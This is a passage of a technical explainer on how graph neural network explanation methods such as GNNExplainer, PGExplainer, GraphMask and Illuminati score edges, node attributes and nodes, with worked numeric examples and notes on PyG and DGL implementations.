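# Edge importance and node-attribute importance in explanations of graph neural networks

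## Graph neural networks and what an explanation of one contains

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that connect pairs of them. Molecules have this form, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so do social networks and road maps. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions from graphs. Its inputs are usually the edges and a list of numbers for each node, called the node's attributes or, in many papers, its features. An explanation of a prediction describes which parts of these inputs the prediction depended on, normally with a score for each part.

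Cora, a standard dataset in GNN research, is a convenient example. Each node is a research paper and each edge is a citation. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) lists 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and 1,433 attributes per paper. The attributes record which words the paper uses, and the task is to sort the papers into seven classes. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of the citations.

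A much smaller version might have five papers, A to E, with links joining A to B, A to C, C to D, and D to E. The vocabulary has two words, "gene" and "neuron". Paper A uses only "gene", so its attributes are (1, 0), while B and C use only "neuron" and have attributes (0, 1). If a GNN classifies A as a paper about neural networks even though its only word is "gene", the citations presumably mattered. But they mattered because of the words in the linked papers, and a link to a paper on genetics would have had a different effect. It is not obvious whether an explanation should credit the edge, the word or the neighbouring paper as a whole.

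### Message passing

A GNN works in layers. Inside the network a vector of numbers, called a representation, stands for each node. At the start this vector is just the node's attributes. Each layer then replaces every representation with a new one. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models follow the same procedure, which has three steps:

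1. **Message.** For each edge, the network computes a message from the current representation of the sending node. Some models also use the receiver's representation or data attached to the edge.
2. **Aggregation.** The network combines all the messages that arrive at a node, for instance by adding them up.
3. **Update.** The network computes the node's new representation from the combined message and, in many models, the node's old representation.

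In symbols, for a node $i$ with neighbours $N(i)$:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = U_l\Big(h_i^{(l)},\; \sum_{j \in N(i)} M_l\big(h_i^{(l)}, h_j^{(l)}, e_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the representation of $i$ after $l$ layers, $e_{ij}$ is any data attached to the edge, and the sum is the aggregation step. Training determines the message function $M_l$ and the update function $U_l$.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is one of the simplest cases. For node $i$ its rule is

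$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big)$$

where $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that all nodes share, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function (often one that sets negative numbers to zero), and $d_i$ is the number of links at node $i$. The message from $j$ is therefore $j$'s own representation, scaled by a number that depends only on how many links the two nodes have. For the whole graph at once, the same rule reads

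$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\tilde{D}^{-1/2} \tilde{A} \tilde{D}^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big), \qquad \tilde{A} = A + I$$

where $A$ is the table of edges, with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes, $I$ adds a 1 for each node's link to itself, and $\tilde{D}$ holds the link counts $d_i$.

That link from a node to itself is called a self-loop. The GCN's update step does not use the node's old representation separately, so a node's own attributes enter its next representation directly only through the self-loop. Without it, paper A's representation after one layer would contain nothing of A's own text. GraphSAGE, another common GNN, has no self-loop but gives the node's own representation a separate weight matrix in the update. Kipf and Welling acknowledge that their rule assumes self-loops and ordinary edges are equally important. For datasets where that assumption is poor, they suggest replacing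 $I$ with $\lambda I$, where training could set $\lambda$.

In the five-paper example, A has three links, B has two and C has three, counting self-loops. In the first layer, A receives its own attributes with weight 1/3, B's with weight $1/\sqrt{6}$ (about 0.41) and C's with weight 1/3. Before the weight matrix is applied, the sum is 0.33 for "gene" and 0.74 for "neuron". Most of A's representation after one layer comes from its neighbours.

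A second layer brings in D, whose words reached C in the first layer and now travel on to A. Paper E is three steps away, and its words never arrive. In general a GNN with $K$ layers draws on nodes up to $K$ steps away. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, call this region the node's computation graph and base their method on it, since an explanation of the prediction for a node has no need to go beyond it. (In a GCN there is a small exception. The link from D to E raises D's link count, which slightly lowers the weight on D's message to C.)

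### Classifying a node and classifying a graph

After the last layer, the network has one representation per node. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual tasks that use these representations. In node classification, such as sorting the papers in Cora, a small ordinary neural network predicts each node's class from its final representation. In graph classification, the data consist of many separate graphs and the network gives each one a label, such as whether a molecule causes mutations or whether a piece of code has a security flaw. It first pools the graph's node representations into a single vector by taking their mean, maximum or sum, and then classifies that vector.

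In node classification, other nodes can influence the prediction about paper A only along edges that lead to A. Ying and colleagues point out that an explanation therefore tends to be one connected piece of the graph, because an edge with no path to A cannot affect the result. In graph classification, pooling removes this restriction. Every node in a molecule contributes directly to the pooled vector, so two important groups of atoms can be far apart with nothing important between them. A node that loses all its edges still affects graph classification through its own attributes, but it has no effect in node classification unless it is the node being classified.

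### Scores for edges, attributes and nodes

PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, defines an explanation as one score for every attribute of every node and one score for every edge (Fey, Sunil and colleagues, 2025, *PyG 2.0*). For Cora, that would be about 3.9 million attribute scores and 5,429 edge scores, although for any one paper in Cora, only the scores in its computation graph matter.

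Neither set of numbers gives a score for each node. He, Ji and Huang (2023) argue in *ILLUMINATI* that nobody can measure a node's importance directly, because a node consists of its connections and its attributes. Their method scores edges and attributes first, then combines the two into a score for each node. They conclude from their experiments that ranking nodes well requires both edge and attribute scores. This claim most needs testing, because several well-known methods leave out one of the two.

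Many of these methods use masks. An edge mask is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the messages, and an attribute mask scales the attributes in the same way. Software adjusts the numbers so that the masked input still yields the original prediction. GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, uses both kinds, but all nodes share one attribute mask, so the word "neuron" gets one score for the whole explanation, whichever paper it occurs in.

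PGExplainer, introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), scores only edges. Luo and colleagues deliberately left out attributes because, they argued, explaining attributes in a GNN is much like explaining them in any other neural network, which other researchers had already studied extensively. He and colleagues disagree, arguing that because a GNN's computation is nonlinear, the same attribute can have different effects in different nodes. Illuminati therefore gives each node its own attribute scores. In the small example, "neuron" might matter a great deal in B and hardly at all in D. An attribute mask shared across nodes cannot represent that difference, and neither can a method that scores only edges. He and colleagues also discuss GraphMask, which scores edges separately for each layer of the network.

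Other methods don't use masks. PGM-Explainer (Vu and Thai, 2020) picks nodes at random, replaces their attributes with the average over all nodes, and records whether the prediction changes. After many repetitions, it fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities, that includes the important nodes. It never alters an edge, so its node ranking depends entirely on changes to node attributes. SubgraphX searches through connected pieces of the graph and scores each with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. GraphLIME (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) takes the nodes within a few steps of the node being explained, fits a simpler model that relates their attributes to the GNN's predictions for them, and returns the few attributes with the largest coefficients.

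| Method | Edges | Attributes | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Yes | Yes, shared by all nodes | Only by conversion from edges |
| PGExplainer | Yes | No | Only by conversion from edges |
| GraphMask | Yes, for each layer | No | Only by conversion from edges |
| PGM-Explainer | No | No | Yes |
| SubgraphX | No | No | Yes, as a connected group |
| GraphLIME | No | Yes, for one neighbourhood | No |
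| Illuminati | Yes | Yes, specific to each node | Yes, from edges and attributes |

The conversion in the last column can be done in more than one way. Longa and colleagues give each node the average score of the edges that touch it, so that they can compare edge-based and node-based methods on equal terms. Taking the maximum instead would produce a different ranking from the same edge scores. When a study reports that an edge-based method ranks nodes poorly, the conversion may be partly responsible. The categories are also open to dispute. The table follows He and colleagues in treating SubgraphX as a method for nodes, whereas Longa and colleagues list it among those that score edges.

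### Two meanings of "explaining nodes"

The literature uses the phrase "explaining a node" in two senses, so two statements about GraphLIME that seem to contradict each other are both correct. Huang and colleagues say that their method, GraphLIME, explains nodes, meaning that it explains the prediction made for a node, for example why the GNN put paper A in its class. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023), which extends GraphLIME, states that GraphLIME "cannot be used to explain nodes", meaning that it does not rank nodes and so does not show whether B or C had more to do with that prediction.

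Explaining the prediction for a node is part of node classification, and the explanation can take any form, including a list of words. An explanation can rank nodes by how much they contribute to a prediction in either node classification or graph classification. The ranked nodes might be the papers around A, the atoms in a molecule, or the lines in a computer program.

Much of the best-known evidence on combining edge and attribute scores is about ranking nodes, and most of it comes from graph classification. He and colleagues write that "node explanation" requires both kinds of score, referring mainly to experiments in which a GNN labels a whole program or smart contract as vulnerable or safe and the explainer ranks the statements or functions inside it. They compared edge-only, attribute-only and combined rankings on those datasets. They also tested node classification on the citation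 datasets Cora and Citeseer, but there they compared Illuminati only with GNNExplainer. Their claim therefore has less direct support in node classification than the term "node explanation" may suggest.

### What "accurate" can mean

Researchers check explanations in three main ways. They keep only the top-ranked parts of the graph and see whether the prediction stays the same, delete those parts and see whether it changes, or build a graph whose important parts are already known and see whether the importance scores match.

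For the first test, He and colleagues use a measure they call Essentialness Percentage (EP):

$$EP = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[y_s^{(i)} = y^{(i)}\big]$$

Here $y^{(i)}$ is the label the GNN predicts for the full graph $i$, $y_s^{(i)}$ is the label it predicts when only the top-ranked nodes remain, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. If 87 of 100 predictions stay the same, EP is 87%. The formula also applies to node classification if $N$ counts the nodes whose predictions are being studied.

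EP is easy to understand, but it depends on how many nodes the researcher keeps, and any ranking scores 100% if nothing is deleted. It also registers only changes of label. With seven classes, the probability of the predicted class could fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and still be the highest, which would count as a success. In addition, a GNN gives some label even to an empty graph. He and colleagues note that their models for smart contracts default to "vulnerable" and their models for other code to "benign". A graph that already has the default label may well keep it however poor the ranking is, so a raw EP figure means little without a comparison. Longa and colleagues use a finer measure called sufficiency, the average drop in the predicted probability as they vary how much of the explanation they keep.

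Deleting the important parts can give a different result from keeping only those parts. In the small example, B and C both supply the word "neuron". Keeping B alone might be enough to preserve the prediction for A, but deleting B alone might change nothing, because C is still there. B would then look important on one test and unimportant on the other, and neither result would be a mistake. He and colleagues report both measures and advise treating them as separate goals. Longa and colleagues apply the deletion test only to graph classification. In node classification, the deletion may remove the node being classified, leaving no prediction to compare.

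For the third test, researchers build the graph themselves. Ying and colleagues took a random graph of 300 nodes and attached 80 small "houses" of five nodes each. A node's class depends on whether it is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or in no house. The right explanation for a node in a house is the house itself, so a good method should score the house's edges higher than other edges. Longa and colleagues call agreement with the right explanation "plausibility". They measure it as the area under the ROC curve, roughly the chance that a random node from the planted pattern scores higher than a random node from elsewhere.

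This test has a definite answer, but it assumes that the GNN learned the pattern the researchers planted. The GNN may have learned a shortcut instead, in which case the test penalizes an explainer that correctly identifies the shortcut and rewards one that highlights houses regardless. Longa and colleagues reduce this risk by examining only models with at least 95% accuracy on their training data, though a shortcut can also produce high accuracy.

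None of the three tests measures whether an explanation is true of the world. The EP formula compares one output of the model with another and doesn't include the correct class of a paper or program, so an explanation of a wrong prediction can get a perfect score. A planted answer is true only of the artificial graph that contains it. In one of the case studies by He and colleagues, a GNN correctly labelled a short program as vulnerable. The program's flaw was that it used a pointer that led nowhere. The explanation gave weight to the condition on line 6, where a human expert would have chosen line 7. He and colleagues traced this to the training data, in which the safe version of the same program has a different symbol in that condition. The explanation was partly wrong as a guide to the bug, but it was probably a fair description of what the model had learned.

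## How edge and attribute masks are learned and combined to rank nodes

An explainer learns a mask by keeping the trained GNN fixed and changing only the numbers in the mask. It runs the GNN on the masked graph, checks how closely the prediction matches the original, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this a few hundred times. GNNExplainer introduced this procedure for graphs in 2019. Illuminati reuses most of it and adds formulas that combine the learned masks into one score per node.

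### GNNExplainer's objective

Ying and colleagues define importance in terms of information. A part of the graph is important if that part alone is enough to settle what the GNN predicts. Let $G_S$ be a piece of the computation graph, $X_S$ the attributes of its nodes, and $Y$ the predicted class. GNNExplainer looks for the piece that maximizes the mutual information

$$MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

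Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the GNN gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. Because the GNN is fixed, $H(Y)$ is constant, so the task is to minimize the second term. This means finding a small piece of the graph for which the GNN's prediction has low uncertainty.

Each edge can be in or out, so a computation graph with 30 edges has more than a billion possible subgraphs, too many to try them all. Ying and colleagues instead use a random graph in which each edge has its own probability of being present, independent of the others. They run the GNN once on the average graph, where an edge with probability 0.7 has a weight of 0.7, rather than averaging the GNN's output over many random graphs. Jensen's inequality would support this shortcut if neural networks were convex functions (roughly, bowl-shaped). Ying and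 colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but defend the shortcut because it produced good explanations in practice.

The edge probabilities come from a table $M$ of unrestricted numbers. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(m) = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, which lets the software use ordinary gradient descent. The quantity that GNNExplainer minimizes in practice is

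$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X = X_c\big)$$

where $A_c$ is the table of edges in the computation graph, $X_c$ holds the attributes of its nodes, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $y$ is the class that the GNN $\Phi$ originally predicted. If the masked graph gives that class a probability of 0.9, this loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.3, it is about 1.20. The change from entropy has a purpose. A masked graph that made the GNN confident of some other class would have low entropy, but here it has a high loss.

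After the last adjustment, Ying and colleagues remove low-scoring edges, using the highest cut-off that still leaves an explanation of the desired size. In node classification, they then keep only the part connected to the node being explained. Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, extended GNNExplainer to directed graphs with weighted edges. They point out that the highest-scoring edges may not connect to the explained node, so they added a penalty designed to keep at least one edge that does.

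Such an explanation includes a node only if at least one of its edges is kept. He et al. illustrate the risk with a program that frees the same memory twice, on lines 9 and 12. GNNExplainer selected the edges from line 4 to line 9 and from line 5 to line 9. It left out line 12 because none of that node's edges scored highly, even though the bug requires both calls. The omission might reflect what the GNN had learned. Still, a method that selects edges cannot select a node whose edges all score low, even if the node's attributes were decisive.

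### The shared attribute mask

GNNExplainer's shared attribute mask, $F$, has one entry per attribute. Ideally each entry would be 0 or 1, but the software again uses values in between. The obvious way to apply the mask is to multiply the attributes by it. This is often good enough because the GNN's weights for an unimportant attribute tend to be close to zero, so masking it hardly changes the prediction.

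The difficulty is with attributes whose important value is zero. Suppose that a GNN assigns a paper to genetics partly because the paper never uses the word "neuron". The attribute is 0, and 0 multiplied by any mask value is still 0. Masking it has no effect, so the attribute appears irrelevant. To avoid this, Ying and colleagues replace masked values with typical ones:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

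$Z$ is a random draw from the values that the attribute takes in the data. When the mask entry is 1, the two $Z$ terms cancel and the attribute keeps its real value. When the entry is 0, the random value replaces the real one. In the genetics example, some draws would insert the word "neuron" and weaken the prediction, which would push the optimizer to raise the mask entry.

Li and Saúde note that the procedure draws $Z$ once, before the optimization starts, so a different draw can produce a different attribute mask. Drawing many times would reduce this randomness, but each draw requires a new optimization. As an alternative, they replace one attribute at a time with many random values and record how far the score for the correct class falls. This takes less computation because it only requires running the GNN.

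### Penalties for size and indecision

Nothing in the loss so far favours a short explanation. A mask that keeps every edge at full strength reproduces the original prediction exactly. GNNExplainer therefore adds penalties, which the documentation of DGL (the Deep Graph Library, a widely used package for building GNNs) writes as

$$\ell(y, \hat{y}) + \alpha_1 \lVert M \rVert_1 + \alpha_2 H(M) + \beta_1 \lVert F \rVert_1 + \beta_2 H(F)$$

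Here $M$ and $F$ are the masks after the sigmoid, and $\ell$ is the prediction loss. The terms with $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ penalize the size of the scores, which pushes them all towards zero. The terms with $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$ penalize the scores' entropy. For a score $m$, the entropy is $-m \log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, at 0.5. Scores therefore tend to move towards 0 or 1.

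DGL sets the four weights to 0.005, 1, 1 and 0.1 by default, and the GNNExplainer source code in PyTorch Geometric (PyG) uses the same values. However, the edge penalty uses the sum of the scores, while the attribute penalty uses their mean. Raising one edge score from 0 to 1 adds 0.005 to the penalty, regardless of the number of edges. With a shared mask over Cora's 1,433 attributes, the same increase in one attribute score adds about 0.0007. An edge and an attribute that both score 0.6 have therefore been penalized differently. This hardly matters when comparing edges only with edges, but it does matter when a method multiplies edge scores by attribute scores.

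### What Illuminati changes

He and colleagues keep GNNExplainer's prediction loss and learn the edge and attribute masks together. They give each node its own attribute mask. In support, they cite the nonlinearity argument described earlier and GNNs such as the graph attention network, which uses node attributes to decide how much weight each neighbour's message receives. In such a network, an attribute affects both a message's content and its weight, and both effects can vary from node to node.

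A shared mask summarizes which words mattered to the prediction, but it cannot distinguish between two papers that use the same words. A node-specific mask can, but it has many more entries to fit. For a computation graph of 100 papers in Cora, the shared mask has 1,433 entries and the node-specific mask has 143,300, all fitted to a single prediction. With so many entries to adjust, the optimizer may well find masks that preserve the prediction by chance.

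Illuminati also treats every graph as directed. A link between two papers, for example, becomes two edges, one for the message each way, and each edge can have its own score. If users want one score for the link, they can choose how to combine the two edge scores. He et al. report that, in their own practice, some choices work better than the simple average used in GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. The node score needs the separate directions because it treats sending and receiving differently.

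Illuminati multiplies the attributes by the mask but omits the random replacement values that GNNExplainer uses. The mask therefore has no effect on an attribute whose value is already zero, such as a word absent from a document.

### Near-binary masks

A soft mask can give a citation a weight of 0.4, even though a citation either exists or doesn't. The GNN then receives a graph unlike any in its training data, and its output may partly reflect that difference. He and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), who introduced GraphMask in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, make the related objection that a message with any nonzero weight, however small, can still carry information. A low score in GNNExplainer therefore does not guarantee that the GNN could have made the same prediction without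 that edge.

A plain on/off switch would solve both problems, but gradient descent cannot adjust a switch gradually. GraphMask and Illuminati both use a compromise called the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, developed for removing unneeded weights from neural networks. For a mask number $m$, it works as follows:

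$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + m}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma)\big)$$

The number $u$ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so an edge with a middling $m$ is sometimes nearly open and sometimes nearly closed during the optimization. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly $s$ is pushed towards 0 or 1. The second formula stretches $s$ from between 0 and 1 to the slightly wider range $\gamma$ to $\zeta$, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Louizos and colleagues use $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. With these values, an $s$ of 0.95 stretches to 1.04 and becomes exactly 1, an $s$ of 0.05 stretches to $-0.04$ and becomes exactly 0, and an $s$ of 0.5 doesn't change. When $m$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 0.5, roughly half of draws give exactly 0 or 1.

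Illuminati prints the same stretching formula but with the opposite limits, $\zeta$ below 0 and $\gamma$ above 1, which would reverse the mask if taken literally. With $\zeta = -0.1$ and $\gamma = 1.1$, an $s$ of 0.95 becomes $0.95 \times (-1.2) + 1.1 = -0.04$, which the cut-off turns into 0, so a high score would delete the edge. The optimizer would then have to give low scores to the edges that should be kept, which would reverse the final ranking.

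This is almost certainly a notation error. Illuminati describes the stretched range as running from $\zeta$ to $\gamma$, which makes sense if the two letters were swapped, and a reversed ranking would have been very unlikely to preserve predictions as well as the reported one did. PyG's source code for GraphMask also follows the original order, with $\gamma = -0.2$ and $\zeta = 1.2$. An implementation of Illuminati based on its published formulas should use this order too.

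Illuminati uses the nearly binary $z$ only while learning the mask. It computes the importance score as $\sigma(m/\beta)$, without the random number or the stretching, because exact zeros and ones would leave most edges tied.

Fitting a mask to one graph at a time risks what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias, even when the mask is sharp. Because the optimizer is given the GNN's prediction, it can select a tiny piece of the graph that happens to reproduce it, even if the GNN used much more. They tested this on a task that required counting edges of two colours to decide which colour was more common, so the right explanation includes every edge of both colours. GNNExplainer found only 16.8% of those edges, since a single edge of the winning colour is enough to reproduce the prediction. GraphMask found 26.2% when it fitted its hard concrete gates to each graph separately, and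 all of them when one small neural network, trained on many graphs, set the gates from the information available at each layer. Illuminati also fits its masks separately for each graph, so it is open to the same bias.

Another difference is that GraphMask replaces the message on each closed edge with a learned standard message, whereas a closed edge in Illuminati contributes nothing. GraphMask does this because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can behave erratically when most of the messages disappear.

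### From masks to a node score

Once the masks are ready, there is a score $P(i,j)$ for each edge from node $i$ to node $j$ and a score $P(t)$ for each attribute $t$ of each node. He and colleagues first consider multiplying them all, as one would multiply the probabilities of independent events. A plain product would punish nodes with many edges, though: ten edges with scores of 0.9 multiply to only 0.35. They therefore take the geometric mean of each group:

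$$\omega_i = \Big(\prod_{(i,j) \in E_i^+} P(i,j)\Big)^{1/|E_i^+|} \Big(\prod_{t \in x_i} P(t)\Big)^{1/|x_i|}$$

$E_i^+$ is the set of edges that leave node $i$, and $x_i$ is its set of attributes. He and colleagues reject this version because an unimportant edge can drag down an important node. A node with one edge at 0.9 and another at 0.1 gets an edge score of 0.3, and it would rank below a node whose only edge scores 0.4. They also object that the formula ignores interactions between nodes. It looks only at what a node sends, so a node that gathers important messages gets no credit for doing so. (For a node with no outgoing edges, the formula has no value at all.)

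To deal with the weak edges, they replace the geometric mean with another way of combining scores, such as taking the maximum. The node with edges at 0.9 and 0.1 now scores 0.9. They could not simply do the same with incoming edges, because what arrives along an edge depends on the node that sent it. They therefore score each message before they score any node:

$$\omega_{(i,j)} = P(i,j)\; \omega_{x_i}$$

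Here $\omega_{x_i}$ is the attribute score of the sender. The idea behind the multiplication is that a message matters only if the edge lets it through and the sender has something useful to pass on. Each node then gets one score for the messages it sends and another for those it receives, and a final step merges the two:

$$\omega_i^{out} = \text{Agg}_1\{\omega_{(i,j)} : (i,j) \in E_i^+\}, \qquad \omega_i^{in} = \text{Agg}_1\{\omega_{(j,i)} : (j,i) \in E_i^-\}$$

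$$\omega_i = \text{Agg}_2\{\omega_i^{out},\, \omega_i^{in}\}$$

$E_i^-$ is the set of edges that arrive at $i$. Users can choose the two aggregation functions to suit different GNNs. He and colleagues use the maximum for $\text{Agg}_2$ in their experiments. If $\text{Agg}_1$ is also the maximum, a node's score is the score of the most important message that it sends or receives.

The attribute score $\omega_{x_i}$ is still a geometric mean, however, and the fault that He and colleagues found for edges affects it more strongly. Suppose that a paper uses 20 of Cora's 1,433 words, and that the scores of the other 1,413 stay at 0.5 because masking a zero has no effect. The paper's attribute score is then 0.50 if all 20 words score 0.95 and 0.48 if they all score 0.05, so the words that the paper uses hardly affect the result.

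He and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this. When nobody needs scores for individual attributes, all of a node's attributes can share one mask entry, and the optimizer learns $\omega_{x_i}$ directly. This also takes much less memory. It seems better for ranking nodes whenever they have many attributes, most of them zero.

### A worked example

This example uses four nodes unrelated to the papers in the earlier example. A, B and C each send one message to T, and T sends none.

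| Sender | Edge score | Attribute score | Message score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The edge-only ranking is A, C, B, and the attribute-only ranking is B, C, A. The combined ranking is C, B, A, so C comes first even though neither score alone puts it there. A ranks below C because its attributes carry little information, despite its strong connection to T, and B does because most of its informative message doesn't reach T. The example was built to make the three rankings disagree, and only experiments can show whether the combined one is more accurate for real GNNs.

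The order of A and B is sensitive to the edge mask's temperature $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ without changing the underlying mask numbers would change the edge scores to 0.99, 0.16 and 0.84. The edge-only ranking would stay the same, but the products would become 0.20 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.59 for C, which would rank A above B. A combined ranking depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so anything that stretches one set of scores relative to the other can alter it, including the temperature and the unequal penalties described above.

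T's score comes entirely from the messages it receives. With the maximum at both steps, T gets a score of 0.49 from C and ties with it for first place. Such ties are unavoidable under this rule, because the top message's full score always goes to both its sender and its receiver. T's score would be the same whether its own attributes scored 0.01 or 0.99, because a node's attributes enter the formula only through the messages it sends.

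If the links run both ways, T also sends messages. If T has an attribute score of 0.95 and its edge to A scores 0.8, the message from T to A scores 0.76, and T rises to 0.76. A also rises to 0.76 because it receives that message. This moves A from last place to joint first, even though its own attributes and the message it sends haven't changed.

A self-loop would let T send a message to itself and so get credit for its own attributes directly rather than through A. The formulas include this message only if the graph lists the self-loop as an edge with a score, and common software often doesn't list it that way. When a GNN layer adds self-loops itself, as a GCN layer normally does, PyG's message-passing code fixes their mask values at 1 instead of training them. The node's own attributes still reach the prediction, but no learned edge score describes that path. A user could treat the self-loop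 as an edge with a score of 1, and T's message to itself would then score 0.95.

### Other ways to turn edge scores into node scores

Most methods that score edges have no attribute score to multiply by, so ranking nodes requires another rule. In *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023) ranked a node's neighbours, but not the node itself, by their influence on the node's classification. For PGExplainer, they gave each edge's score to the node that sends the message along it. They reasoned that if the edge from $i$ to $j$ is important, the information coming from $i$ must be important.

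Sender credit follows the direction in which information flows, and it avoids raising T's score merely because T receives messages. But it assumes that an edge's score reflects the importance of the sender's attributes, which Illuminati is designed to measure separately. An edge score can in principle reflect the content of the message, because optimization tends to remove edges that carry nothing useful. If it did so perfectly, a separate attribute score would add nothing. In the worked example the two scores differ, with 0.9 for A's edge and only 0.2 for A's attributes.

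| Rule | A | B | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the sender (Llorente and colleagues) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left out |
| Average of all edges that touch the node (Longa and colleagues) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Highest edge that touches the node | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Illuminati, with the maximum at both steps | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

All the edge-based rules agree about A, B and C, because each of these nodes has only one edge. They differ on T, which one rule leaves out, another ranks third and another ranks joint first. In a real graph most nodes have several edges, so the choice of rule would affect many more nodes.

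Llorente and colleagues ranked nodes with GNNExplainer without converting edge scores to node scores. They used PyG's version of the method with a mask on nodes instead of edges, and took the mask's values before the sigmoid so that high scores would not bunch together near 1. In PyG's current code, such a mask multiplies all of a node's attributes by a single number, so the result is what this report calls an attribute-only ranking. He and colleagues instead ranked nodes from GNNExplainer's edge scores. Two studies can therefore both report how well GNNExplainer ranks nodes, even though one measures the importance of attributes and the other the importance of edges.

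### Mask options in current libraries

Users choose which masks to use in PyG. The documentation of its *torch_geometric.explain* module lists three kinds of node mask, and users can also turn the node mask off.

| PyG option | Numbers in the mask | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `object` | One per node | Scales all of a node's attributes together |
| `common_attributes` | One per attribute | Shared by all nodes |
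| `attributes` | One per attribute of each node | Node-specific |

For `attributes`, PyG's code creates a separate number for every attribute of every node, although the documentation's description of masking each feature "across all nodes" could suggest a shared mask. For edges, PyG's GNNExplainer uses either one number per edge or no mask. The code in *utils.py* applies each edge's number in every layer of the network, so an edge's importance cannot differ between layers.

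The main example in PyG's tutorial, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, runs GNNExplainer with node-specific attribute masks and an edge mask. This differs from the method Ying and colleagues published and is closer to Illuminati. An older PyG class for GNNExplainer, now deprecated, used one attribute mask shared by all nodes by default. PyG's PGExplainer raises an error if a user requests any node mask. PyG's GraphMask adds an attribute mask that the original method lacks. It also averages the edge scores over the layers, which discards the layer-by-layer detail that distinguished the original.

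DGL's GNNExplainer always learns one edge mask and one shared attribute mask. A second version, for graphs with several node types, such as users and games, learns one attribute mask for each type.

Both libraries omit GNNExplainer's random replacement values and only multiply the attributes by the mask, so neither can properly measure the importance of an attribute being zero. At the first step, PyG records which mask entries have no influence on the prediction, and its *base.py* sets their final scores to zero. With a node-specific mask, every word that a paper doesn't use therefore gets a score of zero, even if its absence was the reason for the prediction. With a shared mask, this happens only if none of the papers that influence the prediction use the word.

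That filter is useful for edges, and DGL's code has no equivalent. An example in DGL's documentation explains a single-layer GNN's prediction for one Cora paper, using a subgraph of four papers and 12 edges. Seven of the edges score above 0.8. In a single layer, only edges that lead directly to the explained paper can affect its prediction, and a subgraph of four papers has at most four of those, including a self-loop. At least three of the high scores therefore belong to edges that had no effect. The likely cause is the penalty for indecision. The scores start at random values, which are widely spread in a subgraph this small, and the penalty pushes each one towards the nearer end of the range.

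The attribute scores in the same example have the opposite problem. The six that the documentation prints all lie between 0.26 and 0.30. By default, DGL's optimizer takes 100 steps and changes each mask number by roughly 0.01 per step. A number that starts near 0 and falls at every step ends near $-1$, and the sigmoid of $-1$ is 0.27. These scores probably depend mostly on how long the optimizer ran and little on the words. If a node's attribute score came from numbers this similar, multiplying it by the edge scores would leave the edge-only ranking almost unchanged.

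PyG does not include Illuminati among its explainers, but a user can approximate it with the existing options. Choosing `object` for both masks gives one score per edge and one attribute score per node, the two quantities that the message formula multiplies. Unlike Illuminati, the result would have soft edge masks and GNNExplainer's penalties, and the user would have to write the aggregation steps separately.

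## What the equations of message passing imply

Illuminati multiplies an edge score by an attribute score because a message depends on both. The simplest possible GNN shows how far that reasoning goes. It has one layer, no nonlinear function and one attribute per node, and it classifies node $i$ by the sign of

$$z = \sum_{j \in N(i)} w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the attribute of neighbour $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight on its edge. Each neighbour contributes the product $w_j x_j$. Jesse He, Akbar Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, start from the same kind of model. (Jesse He is not the Haoyu He of Illuminati.)

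### One contribution, two factors

Suppose a neighbour has an edge weight of 2 and an attribute of 3, so it contributes $2 \times 3 = 6$ to $z$. Cutting the edge lowers $z$ by 6, as does setting the attribute to zero or doing both. Measuring the two effects separately and adding them therefore gives 12, twice the true contribution.

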